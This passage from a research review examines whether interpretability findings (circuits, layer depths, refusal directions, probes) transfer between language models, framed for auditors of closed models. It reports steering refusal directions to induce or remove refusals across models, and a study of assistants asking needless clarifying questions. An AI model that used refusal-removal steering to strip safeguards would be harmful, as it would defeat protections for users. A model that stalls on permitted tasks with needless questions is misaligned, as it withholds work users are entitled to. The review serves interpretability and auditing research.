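For 2 + 4, this adds 60° and 120° to get 180°, which is 6 o'clock.

The pizza algorithm takes the midpoint of the two points instead:

midpoint = cos(ω(a − b)/2) · (cos(ω(a + b)/2), sin(ω(a + b)/2))

The midpoint of 2 and 4, which add up to 6, lies towards 3 o'clock. The midpoint of 8 and 10 lies towards 9 o'clock, and 8 + 10 is also 6 on a clock. So the line from 3 to 9 stands for the answer 6, and the network gets its answer from which line the midpoint falls on. This method fails for numbers directly opposite each other, such as 12 and 6, because their midpoint is the centre, which lies on every line. Networks compensate by using several circles with different spacings.

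The clock and pizza algorithms both give correct sums, but an auditor who expected one would misread a network that used the other. The strength of the signal depends on how far apart the two numbers are in the pizza algorithm, but not in the clock algorithm. Networks with ordinary attention tended to learn the clock algorithm, while networks whose attention always weighted both numbers equally tended to learn the pizza algorithm.

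These tasks have many equally good solutions, and it is unclear how often the tasks that language models learn do too. Still, the experiments show that identical behaviour does not guarantee identical circuits.

### Heads that form at similar times

Language models that differ only in seed and size offer a more realistic comparison. Trott studied 1-back heads, which attend mainly to the preceding token, like the head in step 1 of the induction circuit. The study covered 36 Pythia models, with nine seeds at each of four sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters. Trott ran 16 checkpoints of each model on ten English stories and measured how much each head attended to the preceding token.

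At every size, 1-back attention emerged after about 1,000 training steps, or two billion tokens. In larger models it began slightly earlier, rose more steeply and reached a higher peak. The average correlation between training curves was 0.99 for models of the same size trained from different seeds, and 0.95 for models of different sizes. Any two curves that rise once at about the same time will correlate strongly, so the agreement on when the rise began is more informative than these correlations.

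In the 14-million-parameter model, however, the heads tended to appear in layer 3 for some seeds and layer 4 for others. Trott also measured only where the heads attend, not whether they affect the models' predictions.

Tigges and colleagues had already compared whole circuits in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024), using Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. According to Trott's summary, circuits for several tasks developed similarly in models of different sizes. Tigges and colleagues also found that the heads in a circuit could change during training while the overall algorithm stayed the same, so a list of heads may go out of date if the developer keeps training the model. All Pythia models share a developer, a design and nearly identical training data, so neither study shows that circuits would develop the same way in another model family.

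### The same activations up to a rotation

Two seeds could also compute the same thing in different coordinates. Suppose we rotate every vector in a model's residual stream by a matrix R, and adjust each component so that it undoes the rotation when it reads and applies it when it writes. The model's output stays the same, because

(W Rᵀ)(R h) = W h

where h is a residual-stream vector and W is the matrix through which a component reads it. Apart from some details of the architecture and the optimiser, nothing in training favours one rotation over another, so different seeds should end up with different ones.

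In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) argues that rotation accounts for most of the difference between seeds. The evidence comes from nine seeds of Pythia 70M and from a transformer with about 104,000 parameters that McCann trained on sequences of brackets. In most layers, an SAE from one Pythia seed reconstructed another seed's activations worse than a constant guess would. After a single rotation, fitted on one batch of text, the same SAE explained 85 to 99% of the variance in those activations.

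This is weaker evidence for shared features than it seems. In the bracket model, the SAE explained 94 to 98% of the variance even in random noise with the same mean and covariance as the activations. So a rotation might restore good reconstruction just by aligning the directions in which activations vary most. A stricter test is whether a feature is active on the same tokens in both models. In Pythia, the rotation raised the average correlation from nearly zero to between 0.25 and 0.44, depending on the layer, so it recovered only part of the correspondence.

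Another of McCann's results is hard to reconcile with the theory. Before any rotation, SAE features from different Pythia seeds had an average best-match cosine similarity of 0.91 to 0.93. But McCann also finds that the rotation between two seeds looks completely random, and a random rotation in 512 dimensions should leave hardly any features this similar. The features may match because the SAEs all started from the same random values and stayed close to them.

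The bracket model gives more direct evidence about circuits because it is small enough to compare every component. McCann trained four more copies with different seeds but the same input and output weights, and they behaved almost identically to the original. McCann then searched for the best way to match up their heads, neurons and coordinates, and measured how much removing each of ten components harmed each copy. If the copies shared a circuit, the harm in one should closely predict the harm in another, but the correlations were only 0.52 to 0.69.

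The sample of ten components is small, but the result is consistent with the group experiments. Components with different roles can produce corresponding activations, as with the refusal direction in Llama and Falcon-Mamba. McCann therefore predicts that tools based on activations, such as probes, will transfer better than tools based on weights or individual components.

### Different circuits for one task in one model

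Even without a change of model, a circuit found on one set of prompts may not explain another. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested this in GPT-2 Small, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They chose four tasks that researchers often use to study circuits:

- In indirect object identification, the model reads that Mary and John went to a shop and John gave something away, and it must name Mary as the recipient.
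- In entity binding, it must recall which object is in which box.
- In arithmetic, it adds small numbers.
- In sequence completion, it continues a repeated sequence, which is what induction heads do.

They wrote 32 variants of these tasks that kept the task the same but changed the wording, complexity or subject. For each variant, they estimated how much every connection between components contributed to the right answer, and kept the top 5% of connections as the circuit. They then scored how much of the model's performance the circuit preserved on its own:

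faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅))

Here m measures how strongly the model prefers the right answer to a wrong one, C is the circuit, G is the full model, and ∅ is the model with every component's normal contribution removed. A score of 1 means the circuit does as well as the full model.

For each pair of variants, Rai and colleagues tried each variant's circuit on the other. They counted a failure when the borrowed circuit was less faithful than the variant's own by more than sampling noise could explain. Across the three models, this gave 136 comparisons:

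| Task | Transferred both ways | One way only | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Arithmetic | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Counting each direction separately, 172 of 272 transfers succeeded, or 63%. Entity binding accounts for about three quarters of the comparisons, so the totals mostly describe that task. Some failures were large. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for recalling the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on its own prompts, but only 0.27 when the question was about the eighth object. Induction was the only task in which every circuit transferred, which is further evidence that it is unusually general.

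A faithful circuit can also be a mixture of several. Rai and colleagues searched for a single circuit in Llama-3.1-8B using a dataset that was half arithmetic and half entity binding. The resulting circuit had a faithfulness of 0.92 on arithmetic and 0.70 on entity binding, while the circuit they had found from arithmetic alone scored −0.17 on entity binding. Of the mixed circuit's connections, 15% came only from the arithmetic circuit, 55% only from the entity-binding circuit, and 28% from both. A circuit can therefore score high on a set of prompts even if the model handles some of them differently from others. An auditor who studied refusal with a mixture of direct requests and role-play could find a blend of two mechanisms and mistake it for one.

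These results also make a mismatch between models harder to interpret. Rai and colleagues cite Chen and colleagues (2026), who found that several circuits with little overlap can support the same task in one model. As with SAE features, a mismatch may therefore come from the search rather than the models. Repeating the search on new prompts in the source model would show how much disagreement to expect from the search alone.

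### Does the type of attention limit transfer?

Much early work on circuits used models with multi-head attention, in which each head has its own queries, keys and values. Many newer models use grouped-query attention, in which several heads share one set of keys and values to save memory. In multi-query attention, all the heads in a layer share one set.

Usama and Chang argue that this change could stop findings about heads from transferring. They removed individual heads at three depths in six models and counted how many of 30 correct answers changed. They report that removing the most important head changed 43 to 63% of answers in multi-head models but only 20% in grouped-query models.

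However, the models' documentation contradicts three of the four multi-head labels. The Qwen Team's *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) lists grouped-query attention for all its open models, and *Positions Are Not Facts* (2026), which takes its head counts from configuration files, gives the same counts for the two Qwen models here. Google's report *Gemma* (2024) describes the 2B model as multi-query. The fourth label, for SmolLM2, is correct according to a configuration file on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. *Gemma 2* (2024) and Meta's model card *Llama 3.2 1B* (2024) confirm the two grouped-query labels, and *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) gives the head counts for Gemma 2 2B.

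| Model | Label in Usama and Chang | Documented type | Query heads per layer | Key-value heads per layer | Most answers changed by one head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 1.7B | Multi-head | Multi-head | 32 | 32 | 46.7% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | Multi-head | Grouped-query | 12 | 2 | 63.3% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | Multi-head | Grouped-query | 16 | 2 | 43.3% |
| Gemma 2B | Multi-head | Multi-query | 8 | 1 | 43.3% |
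| Gemma 2 2B | Grouped-query | Grouped-query | 8 | 4 | 20.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Grouped-query | Grouped-query | 24 | 8 | 20.0% |

The contrast disappears once the labels are corrected. The only multi-head model scores 46.7%, within the 20 to 63.3% range of the five models that share keys and values. Among those five, the three with the most sharing score highest, contrary to the original claim. But the six models also differ in many other ways, including their training data, so this pattern is not good evidence for the reverse claim either.

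Research on retrieval heads, which copy specific information from far back in the text, suggests that functions can recur in models with different types of attention. Bayram (2026), in *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?*, hid a random passphrase in long passages from books and asked four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to recall it. Two used multi-head attention and two used grouped-query attention. All four had heads that attended to the passphrase when the model answered. These made up 4.1% and 8.5% of heads in the multi-head models, and 4.6% and 7.5% in the grouped-query models. Disabling the 87 retrieval heads in OLMo-2-7B, a multi-head model, reduced accuracy from 100% to zero, while disabling 87 random heads had no effect. Bayram found the same contrast in a grouped-query Qwen model.

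With grouped-query attention, editing a key or value affects every head that shares it, so an experiment that edits one head's keys in GPT-2 has no exact equivalent in Llama 3. Software can hide this difference. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* used a library that gives each query head its own copy of the shared key and value weights, which lets researchers number heads the same way across models. The library also lets them edit one head's copy, even though the original model has no separate key and value weights for that head.

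### What recurs in larger models

The circuits that recur most reliably across models perform simple operations on text, such as attending to the previous token, continuing a repeated sequence or retrieving an earlier phrase. But even when the function recurs, the heads responsible for it can be hard to identify. Bayram used two methods to identify retrieval heads, and in Qwen2.5-7B only 22% of the heads selected by either method were selected by both. An auditor who receives a list of heads therefore also needs to know how the researchers chose them.

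*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) identifies "router heads" in models from three families. The attention of these heads shifts when researchers inject a signal into the model's activations. Qwen3-4B has two, Llama-3.1-8B has one and Gemma-3-12B has two, all with different layer and head numbers.

Components with the same function can also appear in several models without being essential in all of them. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) studied models with 2, 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters that process both images and text. At every size, it found "gaze heads", which track the part of an image that the model needs for its next answer. The search selected 16 heads in the smallest model and 128, 32 and 64 in the others. The 2B model lost 74.5% of its answers when these heads were blocked from the image, but the three larger models kept theirs. The larger models may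 have other routes to the same information. An auditor who disabled the gaze heads in a larger model, expecting the effect seen in the 2B model, could mistakenly conclude that they had identified the wrong heads.

The largest gaze-head model has 32 billion parameters, but most of the other evidence comes from much smaller models. Bayram's experiments go up to 14 billion parameters, and Olsson and colleagues' go up to 13 billion, where their evidence is only correlational. Trott's comparison of training seeds stops at 410 million, and McCann's at about 70 million. It is still reasonable to expect induction and retrieval heads in a closed frontier model built on a transformer, because they help predict almost any text and have appeared in several model families. There is much less reason to assume that a particular head, a fixed number of heads or the effect of removing them will carry over.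 None of these studies tests, at any model size, whether the circuits behind behaviours such as deception recur.

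## Do mechanisms sit at the same relative depth?

Suppose a paper reports that a mechanism works at layer 16 of a 32-layer model. In an 80-layer model, an obvious first place to look is layer 40, which is also halfway through. The general rule is

l′ ≈ l · L′ / L

where l is the layer in the source model, L and L′ are the numbers of layers in the source and the target, and l′ is the layer to try in the target. Researchers who move probes and steering vectors between models often pair layers this way. The rule predicts fairly well where two models hold similar information, but it is much less reliable for predicting where an intervention will change behaviour.

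### Why the rule is plausible

The rule makes sense if every model goes through the same stages and gives each a similar share of its layers. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, looked for such stages by deleting single layers and swapping neighbouring ones in GPT-2, Pythia and Phi models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. Deleting the first layer was catastrophic, but the models tolerated changes to the middle layers well. From this and other measurements, they proposed four stages. The earliest layers join tokens into words and names, and the next ones build features of the context. From about halfway, the model turns those features into candidates for the next token, and the last layers narrow the choice. Lad and colleagues caution that the boundaries are fuzzy and that any specific kind of token may be processed differently, which matters for auditors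 because they usually look for one specific mechanism.

A direct comparison of layers also supports the rule. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, fitted a linear map from every layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B to every layer of Qwen2.5-14B. The maps were most accurate between layers at the same relative depth, so the larger model seems to spread the same computation over more layers. Both models come from the same family, which makes a match more likely.

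*Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (Wolfram and Schein, 2025) compared 24 open models from five developers, with 1 to 70 billion parameters. For each of 2,048 web texts, the study found the ten nearest neighbours in each layer's activations, then scored pairs of layers by how many neighbours they shared. In every pair of models, layers at proportional depths shared more neighbours than other layers did.

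Even here the match is only approximate. In Wolfram and Schein's opening example, layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B and layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B agree on seven of a text's ten nearest neighbours. Llama has 32 layers and Gemma has 42, so matching by relative depth would have paired Llama's layer 10 with Gemma's layer 13. Wolfram and Schein also found that early layers correspond almost one-to-one even when one model is much deeper, while the middle layers of the deeper model are compressed in the shallower one. If layer 10 of Mistral-7B matches layer 10 of Llama-3.1-70B, matching by relative depth would give layer 25 instead, an error of almost a fifth of the larger model's depth.

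How well layers correspond also depends on the input text. Wolfram and Schein compared Gemma-2-9B before and after instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. On web text the two versions matched at every depth, but on prompts that test instruction-following, their late layers matched much less. An auditor of a chat model mostly cares about prompts that contain instructions.

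It is less clear whether some depths match better than others. Wolfram and Schein found about the same similarity at all depths. But *Five Architectures, One Shared Space* (2026), which used a different measure on ten pairs of models, reports agreement of about 0.64 at the final layer and only 0.33 to 0.45 in the middle layers.

### Learning the correspondence instead of assuming it

Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues replaced the fixed rule with a map that a small network learns, a method they call MATCHA (*Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, 2026). They tested it on all 42 ordered pairs of seven chat models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 1 to 8 billion parameters each.

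MATCHA predicts the activations at every layer of the target from those at every layer of the source, using the last token of each prompt. It works like attention, except that it chooses among layers instead of tokens:

1. Each target layer t has a query vector q, which stays the same for all prompts. Each source layer s has a key vector k, which the network computes from that layer's activations on the current prompt.
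2. The network compares every query with every key. The weight of source layer s in predicting target layer t is α(t, s) = softmax(q · k / √d), where d is the length of the vectors and the softmax makes the weights for each target layer sum to 1.
3. The network mixes the source layers in these proportions, and a second learned map, shared by all layers, translates the mixture into the target's activation space.

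Training adjusts both maps to reduce the squared error of the prediction. The weights then form a table with one row for each target layer. If the relative-depth rule were exactly right, each row would have all its weight on one source layer.

Each target layer drew on a band of neighbouring source layers. These bands moved steadily deeper as the target layer did and lay fairly close to the line the rule predicts, but they curved away from it in the middle when the two models had different numbers of layers. The bands were less distinct in pairs that included Gemma. Keeping only the strongest source layer for each target layer made the predictions much worse. So did using the same weights for every prompt, which suggests that the correspondence between layers partly depends on the input.

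Sudakov and colleagues compared MATCHA with a version that replaced its learned weights with the relative-depth rule. They measured Recall@1, the share of test prompts for which the predicted activation was closer to the target's true activation for that prompt than to its activation for any other prompt. With 300 test prompts, guessing would score about 0.003. They also applied a probe, which predicts whether the target's answer to a trivia question is wrong, to activations mapped from the source. The probe's AUC is the chance that it rates a wrong answer as more likely to be wrong than a right one, so guessing scores 0.5.

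| Source and target | Recall@1, relative depth | Recall@1, MATCHA | Probe AUC, relative depth | Probe AUC, MATCHA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same number of layers | 0.727 | 0.833 | 0.646 | 0.683 |
| Deeper to shallower | 0.757 | 0.847 | 0.654 | 0.658 |
| Shallower to deeper | 0.686 | 0.808 | 0.664 | 0.693 |

The relative-depth rule was usually the best of the alternatives. For the probe, it lowered performance by at most 0.037, and when the source was deeper, the difference was within the variation between training runs. MATCHA improved recall about as much for models with equal numbers of layers as for the others. Much of its advantage must therefore come from combining several layers rather than from correcting for differences in depth.

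The bands are also weak evidence about where a mechanism sits. Each layer only adds to the residual stream, so neighbouring layers hold similar information, and a band would probably appear even if the mechanism were in a single layer. The weights show only which source layers help predict the target's activations, so they do not establish at which layer an intervention would change the target's behaviour.

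### Where the refusal direction works

Before transferring anything, Armstrong and colleagues steered each of their 11 models with its own refusal direction at three relative depths (d = 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75) and five strengths. The table shows the highest percentage of harmless prompts that each model refused at each depth.

| Model | Layers | d = 0.25 | d = 0.5 | d = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16 | 2 | 50 | 31 |
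| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 100 | 100 | 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 80 | 38 | 88 | 41 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28 | 3 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 80 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 26 | 5 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 42 | 56 | 100 | 98 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 46 | 100 | 100 | 63 |
| Phi-3-mini | 32 | 58 | 94 | 97 |
| Mistral-7B | 32 | 5 | 20 | 6 |

Matching layers by relative depth can fail even within one model family. Suppose an auditor finds that the refusal direction works at layer 14 of Qwen2.5-7B, halfway through the model, and wants to find it in Qwen2.5-72B. The same relative depth there is layer 40 of 80, but steering at that layer produces no refusals at any of the five strengths tested. Steering at layer 60 makes the model refuse every prompt.

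The auditor could have avoided this mistake by testing the source model more fully. Qwen2.5-7B also refuses every prompt when steered at a relative depth of 0.75, and that depth does carry over. It would help if papers reported every depth at which a direction works, not only the best one.

Searching later in the model does not always help. In all three Llama models, the direction works less well at a relative depth of 0.75 than at 0.5, and in Llama-3.1-8B it barely works at 0.75. In all three Qwen models, however, it works perfectly at 0.75. This could be a pattern within families, but three models from each are too few to be sure.

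A depth counts as working here if the model refuses at least half of the harmless prompts. By that standard, depth 0.5 works in nine of the ten models other than Mistral-7B, which rarely refuses anything. An auditor who always started in the middle would therefore have done well without a source model. The exception is Qwen2.5-72B, where an auditor who borrowed 0.5 from another model would also have failed.

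An older generation of Qwen shows a similar shift. Arditi and colleagues chose a refusal direction from a relative depth of 0.63, 0.53 and 0.58 in the Qwen models with 1.8, 7 and 14 billion parameters, but from 0.78 in the one with 72 billion. They searched only the first 80% of the layers, so a direction from an even later layer might also have worked. The chosen depth doesn't always increase with model size. It was almost the same in Yi 6B and Yi 34B, at 0.63 and 0.62, and Armstrong and colleagues found that the refusal direction still worked halfway through Llama-3.1-70B.

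### One decision at several depths

The depth at which steering works also varies for behaviours other than refusal. *Human Interventions as Labels* (Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe, 2026) studied models acting as assistants in a small simulated workspace. The models often asked needless questions. For example, a user might ask the model to send the draft addressed to Sam, and the model would ask which draft, although only one was addressed to Sam.

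At each layer, they trained a probe to predict whether the model was about to ask a question or act. They then moved the activation along the probe's direction, to a value typical of acting or beyond it, and checked whether the model acted instead. They used training examples to choose the layer and how far to move the activation, then tested those choices once on new examples. At the chosen layers, this changed 72 to 100% of needless questions into actions, while moving the activation along random directions changed none.

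The chosen layers were at relative depths of 0.78 in Qwen2.5-3B, 0.81 in Gemma-2-2B, 0.66 in OLMo-3-7B, and 0.55 in both Mistral-Nemo-12B and Phi-4. An auditor who applied Mistral-Nemo's depth to Qwen would try layer 20 of 36, where the intervention changed no decisions, instead of layer 28, where it changed 97%. Applying Qwen's depth to Phi-4 can work, because it points to about layer 31 of 40, and the intervention was fully effective in Phi-4 from layer 22 to layer 34.

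The strength of an intervention matters too. The high success rates came from pushing the activation well past its typical value when a model acts. When Zavattari and colleagues moved it only to that value, they changed 12 to 20% of decisions in four of the five models. An auditor who tested the right layer with a weak intervention could therefore wrongly rule that layer out.

Probe accuracy was also a poor guide to where the intervention would work. In all five models, probes could predict the decision at layers well before those where changing the activation had much effect. An auditor who steers at the first layer with an accurate probe may therefore see no effect, even though the same concept controls behaviour at later layers.

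These results cover only one behaviour in an artificial setting. Zavattari and colleagues also had to discard eight of 13 candidate families, mostly because the models always asked or never asked. Still, the comparison is unusually direct because the task and procedure were the same for all five models.

### Finding a mechanism and changing it

Even in a single model, the layer where researchers locate something may not be the best place to change it. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) showed this for facts in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model.

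They located each fact with causal tracing. Given the start of a sentence about the city where the Space Needle stands, GPT-J gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. Adding noise to the tokens for "Space Needle" reduces this to 0.001. The researchers then restore the original activations in a few layers at a time and measure how much of the probability returns:

effect = p(Seattle | noise, restored layers) − p(Seattle | noise)

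A large effect suggests that those layers carry the fact. Hase and colleagues then used ROME, a method that rewrites part of one layer's weights, to replace each fact with a false one. Across 652 facts, they compared the tracing effect at a layer with how well an edit there worked. At layer 6, the default layer for ROME, the correlation was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

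Part of the reason is that editing worked at almost every layer. At every layer tested except the last, edits achieved on average more than 96% of the largest possible change, which left little variation in editing success for the tracing results to predict. A successful edit is therefore poor evidence that the fact was stored where the edit was made.

Later work on attention heads supports this. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) found that interventions optimised at 16 random heads often worked as well as those optimised at the heads a localisation method had selected. An auditor who successfully steers the target model at a locus borrowed from another model has therefore not confirmed that the mechanism is there.

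The correlation between tracing results and editing success across layers varies between models. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) tested two models that generate text by filling in masked tokens. The correlation was 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream, where edits also worked in many layers that tracing had not identified.

*Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (Agarwal, Tariq J. and Rajbhar, 2026) is the most recent test and compares larger models, using five from different families with 14 to 72 billion parameters. It studies cases in which a model does a calculation correctly apart from one wrong plus or minus sign, on two kinds of mathematics problem. At each layer, it applies the model's output step to the residual stream to see which sign is ahead. In 70 to 100% of the errors, depending on the model and the task, the wrong sign's lead peaked in the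 last quarter of the layers.

So relative depth did carry over between families for this behaviour. That isn't very surprising, because a sign that the model is about to write has to be settled by the last layer. There is less reason to expect the same regularity for mechanisms further from the output, such as recognising that a request is harmful.

Agarwal and colleagues then tried to correct wrong minus signs by subtracting a "minus" direction at the layers that contributed most. This flipped between 4% and 93% of the signs in the test cases. In Phi-4, the wrong sign's lead peaked in late layers in 97% of errors on one task and 100% on the other, but the intervention flipped only about 4% of signs on each. About 15 layers of Phi-4 push towards the chosen sign, and its lead is large, so removing part of the push makes little difference. An auditor could therefore intervene at the right layers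 in Phi-4, see almost no effect and wrongly conclude that the mechanism was elsewhere.

Zavattari and colleagues found the same kind of gap when they retrained their models to stop asking needless questions. They trained only the layers around the one where steering worked. This succeeded in Qwen2.5-3B, failed in three other model families, and gave different results between runs in Phi-4. They had predicted which models it would work in, partly from the depth of that layer, but the prediction was wrong.

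### How wide a search does a borrowed depth justify?

The relative depth of a mechanism in one model is a useful starting point for finding it in another, but searching only a tenth of the network on either side would often be too narrow. Zavattari and colleagues tested five models, and in only two of the ten possible pairs were the chosen layers within 0.1 of each other in relative depth. Some of the other pairs would still work, because the intervention is effective over a range of layers. Searching a quarter of the network on either side would cover eight of the ten pairs and barely miss the other two. In Qwen2.5-72B, a search that wide starting from 0.5 would also reach 0.75.

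In an 80-layer model, a band extending a quarter of the depth on either side of the middle covers 40 layers, or half the network. The auditor can skip some layers, as long as the gaps are small enough not to miss the mechanism. In OLMo-3, the intervention worked from layer 17 to layer 21 of 32, an eighth of the network, so testing every tenth of the depth seems reasonable. For 80 layers, this means one test every eight layers, or about ten for the whole network, each repeated at several strengths. Using the borrowed depth to limit the search to the band saves about half of these tests if the mechanism is inside it.

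An auditor who finds nothing inside the band should search the other layers before reporting that the mechanism is absent. In the study by Arditi and colleagues, the relative depths for Llama-2 70B and Qwen 72B, the two extremes, were 0.51 apart, about twice what the band allows for. All of these experiments used models with at most 72 billion parameters, and some of the largest departed furthest from the rule. An auditor of a frontier model should therefore plan from the start to search every layer, and use the borrowed depth only to choose which layers to test first.

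## Can a direction or probe found in one model be carried into another?

An auditor who knows roughly which layer to search must still either build a probe or steering vector there or translate one that works in the source model. Researchers have tried translation for a few concepts in open models of up to 72 billion parameters, and the translated vector often works about as well as one built in the target. It can fail completely if the text used to fit the translation is unlike the text the vector is later used on.

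### Fitting a map and carrying a tool through it

Most of these experiments use ridge regression, a form of linear regression that keeps its coefficients small. Armstrong and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. They pick a layer in each model, usually at the same relative depth, and run both models on the same prompts. They record the residual stream at the last token of each prompt and scale it to length one. The prompts need no labels. (Sudakov and colleagues learn which layers to combine instead of picking one.)
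2. They put the source's vectors in the rows of a matrix X and the target's in the rows of Y, so that the same row of each belongs to the same prompt. They then subtract each column's mean.
3. They compute the map W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀY, where I is the identity matrix and λ is a penalty on large coefficients. To choose λ, they leave out each prompt in turn and see which value predicts the missing activations best.
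4. They take the prompts that define the tool in the source, such as 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, and send their source activations through the map.
5. They rebuild the tool from the mapped activations. If the tool is a difference of averages δ, the result is δW, apart from rescaling.

Fitting the map requires the penalty because activation vectors have thousands of entries, and a few thousand prompts can't determine all the coefficients. An important side effect is that the map shrinks towards zero the parts of a vector that lie along directions where the fitting prompts barely differ.

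Recovery is the share of the native tool's effect that the carried tool reproduces. In one run, ten target models refused an average of 2% of harmless prompts without steering. At a medium steering strength, they refused 66% with their own refusal direction and 45% with a direction carried through a map fitted on ordinary questions. Recovery was therefore (45 − 2) / (66 − 2), or 67%. For their main results, Armstrong and colleagues choose a strength for each target, using the lowest of five at which the target's own direction makes it refuse at least half of the harmless prompts.

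Measured recovery depends on the steering strength. With a better map, the same averages give a recovery of 102% at the medium strength and 91% at twice that strength. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (Pinto, 2026) uses a similar ratio to compare a steering vector's effect on a model working as an agent with its effect in ordinary chat. In all five cases that Pinto could score, the ratio was above 1 at some strengths and below 1 at others. Recovery at a single strength therefore can't show whether a carried direction is weaker than the native one or just needs a different strength. Armstrong and colleagues compared whole curves in one run and got 67% for the map fitted on ordinary questions and 95% for the better map.

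### Three tools in eleven models

Armstrong and colleagues tested three tools on their 11 chat models, which make 110 ordered pairs: the refusal direction, a correctness direction, and a probe that classifies reviews as positive or negative. They built the correctness direction from 50 labelled questions by subtracting the average activation for the wrong answers from the activation for the right one. They then used it to answer multiple-choice questions by picking the candidate furthest along the direction. The questions came from ARC, a set of school science questions, and TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions. The baseline was to pick the answer whose words were most probable under the model.

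For each tool, they varied the data used to fit the map. The general set had 5,400 ordinary questions from nine domains. They added unlabelled prompts of the kind each tool works on: harmful and harmless instructions for refusal, questions followed by candidate answers for correctness, and reviews for sentiment. The table gives recovery for refusal and correctness, and accuracy for sentiment, where the targets' own probes averaged 89.5%. A negative recovery means the carried tool did worse than the baseline.

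| Data used to fit the map | Refusal induced | Refusal removed | Correctness (ARC) | Correctness (TruthfulQA) | Sentiment accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | 54% | 71% | 16% | 77% | 81.7% |
| Ordinary questions and task prompts | 102% | 82% | 88% | 98% | 89.6% |
| Task prompts only | 101% | 79% | 87% | 99% | 88.8% |
| Ordinary questions and similar prompts from other datasets | 88% | 78% | 73% | 82% | 88.6% |
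| School mathematics problems only | 2% | 4% | −66% | 15% | 57.5% |
| *Control: random source direction, carried* | 0% | 2% | −149% | −3% | 47.5% |
| *Control: random direction in the target* | 1% | −1% | −150% | −6% | 52.2% |

The map needs very few task prompts to carry the refusal direction between models. With 16 of each kind, 97% of the 500 runs reached a recovery of at least 80%, and the worst reached 44%. In one example, Llama-3.1-70B was asked to name three jobs in computer programming. It answered normally when steered with a direction carried from Qwen2.5-7B through the general map. It refused when the map had also been fitted on task prompts, as it did when steered with its own direction.

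In the controls, random directions of the same size induced at most 1% of the native refusal effect, so the transferred direction did not work merely by disturbing the model.

With task prompts, model family and size made little difference to how well refusal directions transferred. Recovery was 102% both within and between families. A direction from the 1-billion-parameter Llama steered the 70-billion-parameter one with 101% recovery, and the reverse gave 96%. For correctness on ARC, larger source models gave better directions. Recovery ranged from −25% to 89% with the two smallest sources, but was at least 86% with every source of 2.6 billion parameters or more. These results are mildly encouraging for an auditor who wants to carry a refusal direction into a larger model, but less so for an auditor studying a concept that a small model may represent poorly. The two largest models ran in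 a compressed 4-bit form, and nobody has repeated the test on a frontier model.

### Coverage: why the fitting data matter

The mathematics map failed because none of the problems is harmful, so the source's activations hardly vary along its refusal direction and the data provide no evidence about where the map should send it. Such gaps are easy to miss, as the ARC result shows. The general data included 600 ARC questions, but recovery on ARC was only 16%, with an interval that included zero. The correctness direction is applied to a question followed by a candidate answer, whereas the general data contained only the questions.

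Armstrong and colleagues turn this into a score. For a tool δ in the source, coverage is

c = ‖δS‖ / ‖δ‖, with S = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀX

The matrix S multiplies the component of δ along each eigenvector of XᵀX by s / (s + λ), where s is the sum of the prompts' squared deviations from their mean along that eigenvector. Coverage is close to 1 when the prompts vary strongly along every eigenvector on which the tool's direction has a component, and 0 when they don't vary along any of them.

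They then prove a bound. Suppose the target's activations are a linear function of the source's, y = xA + b, plus random noise, both on the fitting prompts and on the prompts that define the tool. Then the angle θ between the expected carried tool and the expected native one satisfies

sin θ ≤ κ√(1 − c²), with κ = ‖A‖‖δ‖ / ‖δA‖

Here κ is at least 1, and it is large when the correspondence between the models compresses the tool much more than it compresses other directions.

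An example in two dimensions shows how this works. Let the tool be (0.6, 0.8) and the penalty 1, and suppose both models use the same coordinates, so that κ = 1. If the fitting prompts have a summed squared deviation of 100 along the first axis and 0 along the second, S multiplies the tool's components by 100/101 and 0:

(0.6, 0.8) → (0.594, 0)

Coverage is about 0.59, and the bound on the error is 54°. The actual error is 53° because the map erased the larger of the two components.

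Now add prompts that vary along the second axis, so that the deviations are 100 and 50. The factors become 100/101 and 50/51:

(0.6, 0.8) → (0.594, 0.784)

Coverage rises to about 0.98, the bound falls to about 10°, and the actual error is 0.3°. The added prompts did not need labels. But the bound depends on κ. If κ were 5, the bound would rule out no angle in the first case and would be 63° in the second.

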